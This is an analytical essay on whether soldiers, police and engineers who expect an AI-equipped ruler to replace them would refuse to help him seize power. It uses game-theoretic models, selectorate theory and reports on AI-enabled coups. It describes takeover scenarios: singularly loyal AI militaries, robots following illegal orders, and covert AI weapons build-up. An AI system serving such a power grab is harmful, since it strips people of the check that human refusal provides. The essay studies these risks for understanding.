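# Why human enforcers who foresee their own replacement by AI might refuse to serve

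## The promise an AI-equipped ruler makes to the people who enforce his rule

Enforcers are the soldiers and police officers whose work lets a ruler use or threaten force, and the engineers who build and run the systems they use. Rulers have always needed enforcers, which has given enforcers some power over them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dependence. If drones, robots and surveillance software could do the work of an army and a police force, and one person controlled them, that person could rule without the consent of soldiers or police.

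Automating force takes time, though. During this transition window, a ruler would still depend on the human enforcers he means to replace. He can promise them rewards for their help, but many of those rewards would come only when he no longer needs the enforcers. Those who see this have a reason to refuse him while he still needs their help.

In a hypothetical case, a colonel commands a brigade based an hour from the capital. A head of government who intends to dissolve the legislature sends someone to ask him to have the brigade hold the approach roads for three days and keep other units out. In return, the head of government promises to make the colonel a general at once and give him a large estate, a pension for life and a seat on the council that runs defence. But the head of government has also openly announced a defence programme that has no place for brigades or their commanders. Within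 about six years, autonomous systems will take over guarding, patrolling and crowd control, under a command network controlled by his office.

A ruler might offer a colonel a promotion, an estate, a pension and a seat in return for his service. The colonel can receive the promotion on the first day, but the other rewards are worth having only if the ruler still honours them in year seven and year twenty. By then the colonel will have no troops under his command, so he will be unable to use them to make the ruler keep the promise.

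### How the need for enforcers limits a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how step-by-step automation could erode human influence over economies, cultures and states. It describes two ways that police, intelligence services and armies tie a government to the people it governs. First, a government cannot antagonise its own forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces can overthrow it or let others do so. (Rome's Praetorian Guard killed several of the emperors it protected.) Second, members of those forces can refuse particular orders, individually or as a whole organisation.

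Standing aside is easy. A colonel who keeps his brigade in barracks fires on nobody and may not even have to explain himself. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, where those battalions could stop other forces from intervening. So a ruler who wants to seize power may need only two or three colonels to act for him, as long as all the others stand aside.

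Rulers' dependence on human enforcers restrains them less than one might hope. Human soldiers and officials have carried out every atrocity on record, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that ideologies have driven people as far as genocide. They claim only that reliance on humans set an outer limit: people kept some influence over what their states did, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The limit also protects some people better than others. If a government is restrained by the risk of harming its own troops' families and neighbours, it can recruit from one region and treat another very badly. Still, even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their security services.

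### A promise that falls due too late

The colonel faces a commitment problem, in which a promise that would benefit both sides fails because the person making it will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

A man about to move to another city faces a similar problem when he asks the woman next door for three weekends' help painting the house he is selling. In return, he offers her three weekends' help with her own house in the spring. Two people paint much faster than one, so both would benefit. But by spring he will live four hundred kilometres away, and nobody can make him drive back. If she thinks about that, she says no, and they each paint alone. He may be honest, but that doesn't help him much, because a dishonest man would have made the same offer.

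If he stays next door instead, he will still want someone to feed the cat and take in parcels in the spring, so he comes to paint as he promised. His promise is reliable because he still needs her, and moving away would end that need.

Rulers have a reason to keep most of the promises they make to soldiers, because they will need the soldiers again. A ruler pays the army in April because he will need it in May. A ruler who is replacing his soldiers with AI asks them to serve during the transition, but much of what he offers in return comes due afterward, when he no longer needs them and has less reason to keep his word.

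The weak point in the ruler's promise is his motive to keep paying, rather than his ability to pay. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which draws its income from something like oil and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states can use their wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the military, and a ruler with a large automated economy could presumably make his colonels equally enormous offers. But the ruler of an oil state will still need his army next year, so he has a reason to keep paying it that the automating ruler will lack.

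The colonel is also worse placed than the neighbour in three ways. His own service brings his replacement closer, since holding the roads for three days puts the ruler in a position to finish the programme. The neighbour could have sued the painter if the painter had signed a contract, but a retired general cannot sue a ruler who has dissolved the legislature and commands the police. The colonel also has more to lose than three weekends. He could lose his income, and perhaps his liberty or his life, if the ruler decides that a man who once helped to seize a capital might do it again.

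The commitment problem means that the colonel cannot infer from the ruler's wealth or present sincerity that the reward will still be available in year seven, though it does not prove that the ruler would break his word.

### The argument that AI removes the check

Well before the current generation of AI, people worried that machines could free rulers from depending on soldiers. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, was an early statement of this worry. It argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement, or with so little supervision that it makes no difference. These weapons did not exist at the time, but some experts cited in the report thought they could arrive within 20 to 30 years.

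Most of the case concerns the laws of war, but one passage is about how rulers treat their own people. Robots feel no compassion, so a dictator could use them to crack down on his population without fear that his troops would turn on him.

The soldier whom Human Rights Watch had in mind holds his fire because he identifies with the person in front of him. The colonel in the invented case may feel that too, but he also refuses out of self-interest. A ruler can get around compassion by choosing enforcers who hate the people they will police, though those enforcers can still work out that they will soon be useless to him. He can win over a self-interested enforcer by offering him something he wants, which mostly doesn't work on a compassionate one. If the ruler could make his promise believable, the self-interested colonel would have no reason left to refuse.

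By 2025 the argument had expanded from weapons to the whole state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the ways power could become concentrated. According to the survey, even dictators currently rely on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who dissatisfies them. A dictator with a military and police force of drones and robots, built to obey him with total loyalty, would no longer face that danger.

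Davidson and colleagues make the longest argument of the four. They consider AI much more advanced than anything available when they wrote, with systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. A leader has to earn and keep the allegiance of human personnel, but an AI workforce could be "singularly loyal", meaning loyal only to one person or a small group.

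They do not think this would happen by default. They expect developers to face pressure to make military systems obey the law, and they worry about how that pressure could fail. In one of their examples, military officials rush to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give them no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots will therefore sometimes carry out illegal orders from the head of state, including orders that make a coup possible.

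Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting. They argue that governments would automate their forces to keep up with rivals and save money, and also because AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction. That condition matters a great deal, because a ruler who no longer needs colonels may still depend on the engineers who build the systems.

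### Before the machines are ready

All these arguments describe a ruler who already has his machines. The scattered remarks in *AI-Enabled Coups* about human cooperation before the ruler gets them matter most to the colonel, because that is when he is deciding.

Davidson and colleagues call human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and they note that soldiers often refuse to assist in coups. They also say that full automation "won't happen overnight". Together, these remarks imply a transition period in which refusal could still stop a ruler.

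The colonel may lose his leverage sooner than he expects, however. Several of the routes to a coup that the report describes require widespread, though not necessarily complete, deployment of military AI, and controlling a fraction of the forces might be enough. A ruler could therefore stop needing the colonel while much of the human army is still serving. An officer who plans to serve for now and reconsider once robots arrive in large numbers could find that his refusal comes too late to matter.

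Davidson and colleagues warn that even if some humans supported a coup leader at first, AI could later let him replace all of them, including his closest allies. They see this as a danger after a coup, because a ruler with no allies to satisfy could act entirely as he pleased. They do not ask whether the allies, who can read the same forecast, would help him in the first place. If the allies would refuse, part of the danger seems smaller than Davidson and colleagues suggest, at least for rulers who cannot do without help.

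The same report gives some reasons to doubt that this would rescue anyone. In another of its hypothetical scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems loyal to his directives will be deployed throughout the executive branch. Officials resign and the media protest, but he replaces the staff anyway. An invented scenario isn't evidence of how often resignations fail, but the mechanism is plausible enough, because when a replacement is ready, the president can fill an official's post as soon as he resigns and doesn't have to dismiss him.

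Other routes hardly involve a bargain. In the illustration with the robot soldiers, the force acquires the machines through ordinary procurement and for a respectable reason. The colonel receives no offer. He goes on serving a lawful force until it can do without him, and he never faces a clear choice between helping a usurper and refusing. Davidson and colleagues also describe a secret build-up, in which AI designs and manufactures weapons without human workers who might notice and raise the alarm. This would require far more advanced technology, since machines would have to do the physical work as well as the thinking. If it became possible, most soldiers would have no transition window to use. Enforcers' foresight can therefore restrain a ruler only if he needs them and they can recognise that he does.

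In those cases, anyone who has to judge the promise, such as the colonel, an engineer with a similar offer or a legislator wondering how far to count on their refusal, should probably start with whether the colonel would expect to gain by serving. That means weighing the good years against the chance in each of them that machines take over his work. If he would gain even on pessimistic assumptions, he will most likely serve.

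If an enforcer's expected gains and losses from serving are nearly equal, his choice depends on what happens to him afterwards, and so on whether the ruler would discard helpers he no longer needs. The ruler might not, since a few hundred pensions would cost a rich automated state very little. Even if he would, this will deter enforcers only if they foresee it early enough to act. A single colonel who refuses is still easy to dismiss, so it also matters whether he and the others can act together.

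The ruler's promise might still be credible if a foreign power guaranteed it, or if AI could make agreements binding, a possibility that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises. The colonel would want such a guarantee, but the legislator has reason to hope that none is possible, because a colonel who can trust the promise no longer has his selfish reason to refuse.

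## Working out whether serving pays for someone who will be replaced

Conscience aside, the colonel should serve if he values the life that service brings him more than the life he would otherwise have. The calculation below compares the two, using made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

### The value of a post that may end

Suppose serving is worth w = 10 a year to the colonel, counting money, rank and comfort together. If he refuses, he leaves the army and lives an ordinary life worth 6 a year. He cares more about this year than next. His discount factor, δ, is 0.9, so a reward of 10 next year is worth 9 to him now, and the same reward a year later is worth 8.1. An endless run of equal yearly rewards, starting this year, is worth one year's reward divided by 1 − δ. An ordinary life is therefore worth 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60, and a career with no risk of replacement is worth 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100.

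The replacement risk, h, is the chance in a given year that machines take over his work. The discard value, D, is what the rest of his life is worth to him once they have. Let V be the value of serving, measured at the start of a year in which he still has his post. He receives w for that year. A year later he still has the post with probability 1 − h, and his prospects are again worth V. With probability h he has lost it, and his prospects are worth D. Both outcomes are a year away, so he multiplies them by δ:

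V = w + δ[(1 − h)V + hD]

Collecting the V terms on one side gives:

V = (w + δhD) / (1 − δ(1 − h))

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) uses a formula of the same form to value a soldier's career under a repressive elite. The yearly risk there is that repression fails and the elite loses power.

If h is 0.3, the colonel has about a 12 per cent chance of still holding his post after six years, which roughly fits the programme the head of government has announced. The denominator is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. If D is 0, serving is worth 10 ÷ 0.37, or about 27, which is less than half the value of an ordinary life. If a secure pension raises D to 60, the numerator becomes 10 + 0.27 × 60 = 26.2, and serving is worth about 71.

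| After replacement | D | Value of serving | Yearly pay that would make serving worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure pension, as good as an ordinary life | 60 | about 71 | 6 |
| Nothing of any value | 0 | about 27 | about 22 |
| Prison or death | −100 | about −46 | about 49 |

Serving and refusing are equally good when D is about 45, or three quarters of the value of an ordinary life.

How the ruler treats people after replacing them matters more than the replacement itself. With D at 60, the colonel gains by serving however soon he is replaced. Even if he were certain to lose his post after one year, he would get 10 now and a discounted 54 afterwards, a total of 64, compared with 60 for refusing. With D at 0, a yearly replacement risk of only 8 per cent is enough to make refusing better. A ruler could make up for a low D with higher pay, but he would have to more than double the colonel's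 pay if the colonel expected nothing afterwards, and multiply it by almost five if the colonel expected prison or death.

A D of 0 is also much worse than the result of a broken promise. If the ruler cancels the estate, the pension and the council seat but leaves the colonel free to find ordinary work, the colonel's D is close to 60, and he was right to serve. So an enforcer who expects only to be cheated of his rewards has no selfish reason to refuse, as long as he can return to the life he would have had anyway. He does have a selfish reason if he expects to end up much worse off than that, because the ruler regards him as dangerous or because automation has destroyed the jobs he might have taken.

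The value of 60 for refusing is also uncertain. It assumes that a colonel who refuses can live undisturbed, because the ruler either fails or bears no grudge. If other officers serve and the ruler wins, he may punish those who refused. If that left the colonel with a life worth only 20, serving would be better even with no pension, since it is worth 27. His choice therefore depends heavily on whether he expects others to refuse with him.

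### When everyone knows the end date

Suppose that, instead of facing a constant yearly risk of replacement, the colonel knows machines will take over at the end of year six, and that D is 0. Six years' pay is worth about 47 to him now, which is still less than 60, and he may not be able to count on even those six years.

Suppose the ruler pays at the end of each year, after the colonel has served. The ruler's only selfish reason to pay is to get another year of service. After year six he will never need the colonel again, so he has no selfish reason to pay for that year. The colonel can see this and will not serve in year six. At the end of year five, then, the ruler knows he will get no service next year whether he pays or not, so he has no selfish reason to pay for year five either, and the colonel will not serve that year. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the colonel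 refuses to serve from the first day.

This backward unravelling works only if both men know the date, follow the reasoning through all six years, and believe that the other has followed it too. It also requires that neither would keep a promise out of decency or habit. An uncertain date weakens the argument, because at the end of any year the ruler may still need the colonel for the next. Suppose the ruler discounts the future as the colonel does, and the colonel leaves for good the first time he isn't paid. With no risk of replacement, the ruler has reason to pay him 10 if a year of his service is worth at least about 11 to the ruler. At a yearly risk of 0.3, it must be worth about 16, and at a risk of 0.8, about 56. So the ruler has less reason to pay as replacement becomes more likely, even if nobody knows the date.

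The colonel can avoid the problem by asking for each year's pay in advance, though the ruler then has to trust him to serve. Neither advance pay nor an uncertain replacement date protects D, because D comes after his service ends.

### Why the ruler's reputation may not help

Normally, a ruler who cheats one general will find it harder to recruit the next. So he may keep an expensive promise to a general he no longer needs, because people he still relies on are watching.

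A ruler loses this reason if he will never recruit anyone again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A ruler with such a workforce would have no recruits to reassure.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses two gunslingers to show why repeated dealings don't always produce trust. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to an open gunfight. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate, because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation later. But a gunslinger shot in the back is dead and can't retaliate. A colonel who has lost his brigade is probably still alive, but he has almost no way to retaliate either.

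Retaliation can also fail when both sides survive. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) discusses a model in which two political parties take turns in office. Each leaves the other's policies alone because the other could overturn its own policies later. A party that rarely holds office has little power to retaliate, so when it governs, it protects its policies with procedures that are hard to change, even though this makes the policies work less well. A replaced enforcer is in a worse position because he won't get his post back, so he has to secure any protection he wants while he is still serving.

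Reputation could still protect some enforcers, because a ruler is unlikely to replace all of them at once. If he replaces the infantry in year three but needs pilots until year six, he has a good reason to treat the infantry well, because the pilots will see what happens to them. The infantry may therefore get their pensions. The pilots would be unwise to take much comfort from this, because when they are replaced, he will no longer need any human enforcers to trust him. A ruler who meant to cheat only the last group would treat the infantry as well as one who meant to keep all his promises.

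### Taking the pay and leaving later

Besides refusing now or serving until the machines replace him, the colonel could serve for a while and then leave.

Suppose again that the machines arrive at the end of year six, and that he is paid for each year in advance. Serving for five years and then going back to ordinary life is worth about 76 to him, compared with 60 for refusing at once and 47 for staying all six years and ending with nothing. If he isn't sure he can leave in time, the plan is still worth trying as long as his chance of doing so is above about 44 per cent.

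Serving and then leaving works much less well when the enforcer can't predict when he will be replaced. With a replacement risk of 0.3 from the first year and D at 0, serving for one year and then leaving is worth about 48, because the machines might arrive during that year. So the plan suits an enforcer who can predict his replacement or thinks he can.

The colonel might be wrong about how long he has, and surveillance could shorten that time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it puts real pressure on the government. If officers have to talk to one another before they refuse, similar surveillance could identify them while their brigades are still at full strength. The plan also assumes that the ruler lets the colonel leave in peace in year five.

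A legislator should worry even if the colonel times his resignation perfectly for himself. The ruler needs the colonel most during the three days when his brigade holds the roads. If the colonel serves then and resigns five years later, he has protected himself, but the legislature has been gone for five years.

### How fast the enforcers' power declines

Whether a ruler can keep buying his enforcers' service depends partly on how quickly they are losing power. Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states, where one state is getting stronger and can't credibly promise to be moderate later.

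In one of Fearon's models, a rising state and a declining state divide something of value every year. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ in the first year and p₂, which is higher, in every later year. It would like to promise restraint, because it doesn't want a war while it is weak. But once it is strong, it will demand as much as the other side will concede without fighting. The most it can credibly offer now is to give up everything for one year. The declining state therefore attacks at once if:

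δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war. Suppose c is 1, δ is 0.9, and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30 to 80 per cent. Everything the two states will ever divide is worth 10. The declining state can expect 6 if it attacks now and 1.9 if it accepts the best credible offer, which gives it everything for one year and very little after that.

Neither side in the model is wicked, and each understands the other's motives perfectly. The declining state is afraid of the peace it would have to accept later, not of an attack. The colonel can likewise distrust the ruler without thinking badly of him.

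Fearon's historical evidence for this is modest. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Powell's argument to states racing to build artificial superintelligence. The bargain between a ruler and his enforcers is closer to some of the domestic cases that Powell brings together. In one, rebels know that their government is weak this year but will probably be strong again next year. It can't give them enough in one year to make peace worthwhile, and they don't believe its promises about later years, so they fight while it is weak. Powell finds the same problem behind coups by rich elites, who strike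 during economic crises because a government of the poor can't commit to keeping taxes low after the crisis.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts these cases into one condition. Two sides divide a flow of benefits and can't bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use force to secure a share, but force destroys some of what they are dividing, and the balance of power changes over time. Let B be the value of the whole flow. Let M₁ be what the rising side could secure by force and M₂ what the declining side could secure. Bargaining must fail if:

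δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side of the inequality measures how far power is shifting, and the right side measures what the two parties save by not fighting. No bargain can hold if the shift is larger than the saving.

With a benefit of 1 a year and δ at 0.9, B is 10. If the ruler and his enforcers could each secure 4 by force today, fighting would waste the remaining 2. If the ruler will be able to secure 5 next year, the left side is 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5, which is less than 2, so a bargain is still possible. If he will be able to secure 8, the left side is 3.2, which is more than 2, so no bargain can hold.

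In the slower case, the ruler can buy his enforcers' service one year at a time. Powell shows in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the declining side will wait if this year's payment makes up for the power it loses by waiting. Suppose the enforcers could secure 4 by acting now or 3.5 by acting next year, and they discount next year's gains by a factor of 0.9. They would need 4 − 0.9 × 3.5 = 0.85 this year to wait, and the ruler has 1 to give. If they could secure only 1 next year, they would need 3.1, which he can't pay.

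This is the colonel's plan to take the pay and leave later, except that the ruler sets the payments. Each year he offers the enforcers just enough to make waiting worthwhile, and as they grow weaker, the offers shrink. They may be right to accept every offer and still end up with no power. A ruler who understands this will automate gradually. Powell reports a related result from a later model of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. War requires a sudden jump in power, so the states never fight if each small concession changes the balance only slightly.

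AI might produce such a jump, for example if a single command network took over every base in the same month. Powell wonders whether real shifts in power are often as large as his condition requires, since a side that is losing power can usually spend more of its resources on arms. Enforcers can't easily do that when the ruler controls the budget. But the ruler also controls the timetable, unlike most states in these models, so he can avoid a jump unless a foreign rival or a political crisis forces him to hurry.

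The ruler may also have more money than the models assume. Bargains fail in these models because the side that will be stronger later can't pay enough now, and Powell notes that loans or foreign aid would ease the problem. If the ruler could borrow against the profits of an automated economy, he could pay his enforcers much more during the transition. Without such loans, profits that come only with the machines would arrive too late to help him.

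Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) make a more basic objection in *The Armed Peace*. They argue that this account of war explains why the declining side fights, but not how fighting solves the commitment problem. Refusal raises the same question, because the colonel secures nothing if he resigns and the programme goes ahead. His refusal has to stop the ruler or the machines, or at least win him something the ruler can't take back. Otherwise he will face the same problem next year with less power.

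### Soldiers who expect the army to shrink

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, describes a country where soldiers can take power themselves as well as refuse to serve. A rich elite may keep an army to hold back democracy. If repression fails, a new democratic government inherits the army and can't disband it for one period. The government will disband it after that, because in the basic model the army has no use except repression. The soldiers know this, so when they decide during that period whether to stage a coup, they count only what the government pays them then, because they don't believe its promises of later pay.

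To prevent a coup, the government must offer each soldier at least:

[δ/(1 − δ)] × γ × (m − a)

The chance that a coup succeeds is γ, the yearly pay soldiers would give themselves if they ruled is m, and an ordinary income is a. With the colonel's figures of 10 for m, 6 for a and 0.9 for the discount factor δ, the new democracy would have to pay each soldier 36γ to prevent a coup. A military government would already tax as heavily as it could to pay its soldiers 10 each, so the democracy can't raise more than that. It can therefore prevent a coup only if the chance of success is below about 28 per cent. At 50 per cent it would have to pay 18. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the government would always rather pay if it could. They find the same outcome when each side can respond to everything the other has done in the past, which might have allowed trust to grow.

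These soldiers rebel even though they would return to ordinary work once replaced, and the model rules out any punishment of former soldiers. So a D of 60 isn't always enough, because an enforcer who has a good chance of seizing power compares his pension with what a coup could bring him instead of with ordinary life. In the colonel's case, serving with a secure pension was worth 71. If he, like the model's soldiers, got no pay in the year of a coup and lived with its result from the following year, and if success was then worth 100 to him and failure 60, a coup would beat serving once its chance of success passed about 47 per cent. If failure meant prison or death, at −100, he would need a chance of about 89 per cent, so the model's lenient treatment of failed plotters is much of the reason its soldiers are so willing to rebel.

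The result gives legislators reason to doubt that enforcers' foresight will protect democracy. Here, a democratic government can't keep its promises, and the soldiers who foresee this overthrow it. An elected government that planned to automate a lawful army could face the same problem.

Costa Rica is one of the paper's examples of a country that avoided military dictatorship. It disbanded its army in 1949 and remained democratic, while Guatemala and El Salvador came under repressive military dictatorships in the 1950s. Acemoglu and colleagues present this comparison as consistent with their model, not as a test of it. A short civil war had already decimated Costa Rica's forces before the government disbanded them, so its soldiers may have had little power left.

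The model's new democracy disbands its army because it has no use for repression, whereas an autocrat who automates still wants repression but gets it from AI. Former enforcers who know how to use force may therefore worry him in a way they would not worry an elected government, so their D could be well below that of the soldiers in the model.

A foreign threat may make the government's promises to its soldiers more believable, because the government needs its army until the threat disappears. In an extension of the model that includes such a threat, the other figures stay the same as before. If the threat has a 30 per cent chance of disappearing each year, the government can prevent coups that have up to about a 34 per cent chance of success. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the limit rises to about 53 per cent. This works because only soldiers can defend the country. If machines can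 defend it better, a foreign threat gives the government a reason to replace its soldiers sooner.

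## What selectorate theory says when the ruling coalition shrinks

So far the colonel has chosen between serving one ruler and going home. But someone else may want his brigade too, such as a rival general or the legislature that the ruler means to dissolve. Selectorate theory models mathematically how leaders stay in power when challengers compete for the same supporters. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives a compact version, and *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the same four political scientists, develops it at length.

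### How a ruler and a challenger bid for support

The selectorate, S, is everyone who could be among a ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the group of supporters he must keep to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the size of W depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and W might be a small group of powerful members.

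Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as the colonel's estate, which go only to people the leader picks. They can also provide public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs ten supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs 100, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the public good. Leaders with small coalitions therefore rely on private rewards, and people outside the coalition get little.

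In each round of the model, the ruler names a coalition and offers it a package of goods, while a challenger makes a competing offer. The ruler falls if fewer than W of his supporters stay with him and at least W people back the challenger. People like some leaders more than others, out of friendship or shared ideology, and a leader prefers supporters who like him because they are harder to lure away. Everyone knows who likes the present ruler, but nobody learns who likes the challenger until he takes office.

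This gives the challenger a commitment problem. He needs defectors to win, but once he has won, he will rebuild his coalition from the people who suit him best, and the defectors may not be among them. A defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S. The ruler has already picked the people who suit him, so their places are safe in the model. If S is 100,000 and W is 5,000, a supporter who stays is certain of his place, while one who defects has a 5 per cent chance of a lasting place with the challenger. The lower that chance, the riskier it is to defect, and the resulting loyalty to the ruler is called the loyalty norm.

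That difference makes loyalty cheap. Suppose there are only private goods, and twice the money is worth twice as much to a supporter. Let ẑ be what each supporter would get if a leader shared his entire yearly revenue among W people. The challenger can offer ẑ for one year, but after that he will pay only what any secure ruler pays, which is z. A supporter who stays gets z every year. One who defects gets ẑ once, and then has a W/S chance of getting z every year afterwards. With δ as the discount factor, the two choices are equally good when:

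z = ẑ(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

With δ at 0.9 and W/S at 0.05, z is about 10.5 per cent of ẑ, so the ruler can keep his coalition and have almost nine tenths of the revenue left. If W were half of S, he would have to pay about 18 per cent.

Under the formula, patient supporters also get less, because they care more about later years, when the ruler's promise is better than the challenger's. A yearly risk of replacement has the same effect as impatience, because it makes later rewards less likely. If the colonel faced the 30 per cent risk used earlier whichever leader he backed, and expected nothing after replacement, the ruler would have to pay about 38 per cent of his revenue to keep him. Automation can therefore make loyalty more expensive long before anyone has a reason to change sides.

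### When the ruler will soon need only fifty people

Now suppose that from next year machines will let the ruler manage with 50 people, and that nobody knows which of his 5,000 supporters he will keep. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being kept. A challenger who will still need 5,000 people, chosen from the whole selectorate of 100,000, offers a 5 per cent chance of a place, so defecting is better. But if the challenger takes over the machines and also needs only 50 people, a defector's chance falls to 0.05 per cent, and staying is better.

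| People each side will need | Chance of a lasting place by staying | Chance by crossing over |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler 5,000, challenger 5,000 | 100% | 5% |
| Ruler 50, challenger 5,000 | 1% | 5% |
| Ruler 50, challenger 50 | 1% | 0.05% |

A challenger will say that he will still need 5,000 people. But if he captures the machines intact, he will have the same reason as the ruler to rely on only 50. Before switching sides, the colonel would want to know whether the challenger could use the machines, and whether anything else, such as elections, would keep the challenger's coalition large.

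The colonel's choice also depends on the value of each place, which may differ. If the ruler shared among 50 people what he used to share among 5,000, each would get a hundred times as much. Suppose satisfaction rises with the square root of income, so a hundred times the money is worth ten times as much to the person who gets it. A 1 per cent chance of a place with the ruler would then be worth twice as much as a 5 per cent chance of a place with the challenger, and the colonel would stay.

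He might still leave if the ruler would treat discarded supporters much worse than the challenger would. In the earlier calculation, a secure career was worth 100 to him and an ordinary life 60. If both sides let discarded supporters return to ordinary life, staying is worth 60.4 and crossing over to the challenger who needs 5,000 people is worth 62, a gain too small to justify risking execution. If only the ruler would leave them with nothing, crossing is still worth 62 but staying is worth 1. Even if a place among the fifty were worth ten times as much as his present career, staying would be worth only 10.

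The same arithmetic applies to a challenger who needs only 50 people but can be trusted to leave the rest alone. The colonel has almost no chance of a place in his coalition, but defecting is still worth about 60. So in the model, defection makes sense only if the other side will keep needing many people or will protect those it doesn't need. In the basic theory, people outside the coalition live on public goods alone, and leaders with smaller coalitions provide fewer of them. The colonel's discard value would therefore tend to fall as the coalition shrank.

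Supporters wouldn't all face the same 1 per cent chance, because everyone in the original model knows who suits the ruler. The 50 people closest to him would know they were safe, and the other 4,950 would know they weren't. Those 50 might welcome the change. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that members of a small coalition gain when it shrinks further, as long as they keep their places, because fewer people share the rewards. An officer who hears in confidence that he is one of the 50 has a reason to stay loyal, but he can't easily find out how many other officers have been told the same.

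If machines let the ruler rule alone, selectorate theory no longer applies. *Selectorate Theory*, a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the theory's premise as "no leader can rule alone." A ruler who could would have no supporters for a challenger to lure away, and no reason to outbid the challenger.

### When supporters trust neither side

The original model treats a ruler's supporters as perfectly safe under him, which is odd because many autocrats have turned on their own supporters. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, compares two extreme versions of the model. In the first, as in the original, supporters are unsure only about their future under the challenger. In the second, they are equally unsure of their places under the ruler and under the challenger. The ruler then has no advantage, and because the challenger will offer everything he can, the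 ruler must do the same.

Zeilberger's numerical example has 10,000 people in the selectorate, a coalition of 300 and a discount factor of 0.55. The ruler keeps about 20,780 units of revenue when his supporters feel safe with him, and nothing when they are equally unsure of both sides. However, the goods he provides in the second case would cost more than the revenue the stated inputs produce. Solving the equations again with those inputs gives a similar result. The ruler keeps about 19,400 in the first case and still nothing in the second, while each supporter's private reward rises from about 33 to 43. He also provides more public goods in the second case, though Zeilberger admits that this is hard to reconcile with Stalin or Idi Amin.

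Supporters who survive a purge can therefore gain from it, because the fear it causes forces the ruler to pay them more. Zeilberger suggests that this may be why supporters permit purges, and that some may even try to make their colleagues' positions less secure. Officers who watch the ruler dismiss the first brigades might likewise see a chance to ask for more money rather than a warning.

Zeilberger expects real autocracies to fall between the two extremes, with the ruler always keeping some advantage because supporters learn more about a leader once he is in office. Automation could reverse this advantage. If the ruler's defence programme has no place for brigades, the colonel will value the ruler's promise less as he learns more about the programme. He might reasonably prefer the challenger despite knowing less about him.

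In both versions, the ruler can make some believable promises about later years. If nobody believes either side's promises, only immediate payments count, and the side with more to hand out wins. That will usually be the ruler, since he controls the treasury. His enforcers might extract almost everything he has during the transition window, but they keep the money only if they can spend it or get it out of the country before he can take it back.

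The ruler is worse off if supporters distrust only him. With the same 1 and 5 per cent chances, and a lasting place worth the same on either side, he would have to pay out about 104 per cent of his revenue to hold his coalition for the year. Savings or a loan could cover the extra 4 per cent, so a slightly better chance with the challenger is a weak basis for refusal. He would need far more to outbid a challenger who could credibly protect the people he didn't keep.

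### A would-be autocrat and a ruler already in power

The head of government who approached the colonel already holds office, but under the theory his position is closer to a challenger's, because he is asking people to abandon an elected government, which depends on a large coalition, for a regime whose lasting members he hasn't chosen yet. Even without machines, he could offer most of them only a small chance of a lasting place, and machines make that chance smaller. By staying with the legislature, the colonel keeps the courts and laws that protect him if he loses his post. His selfish reason to refuse is therefore stronger before the takeover than afterwards, when the legislature no longer exists. A usurper can partly solve this problem by recruiting people who know him well. His brother-in-law, for example, can judge better than the colonel who will still be in favour in year seven.

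After a takeover, the supporters who remain gradually become more secure. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) describes established rulers as having already replaced the people they dislike or distrust. According to the 2002 paper, this sorting takes years in reality, so a new autocrat's coalition is unstable. Autocrats who survive the first few years typically last a long time. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds that leaders provide less in total benefits the longer they hold power, which fits the idea that they need to give supporters less over time to keep them loyal.

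An automation programme would start the sorting again. A colonel who kept his place after the takeover has some evidence that the ruler likes him. But the ruler chose him when 5,000 people were needed, and may have no use for him once fewer are, even if he still likes him.

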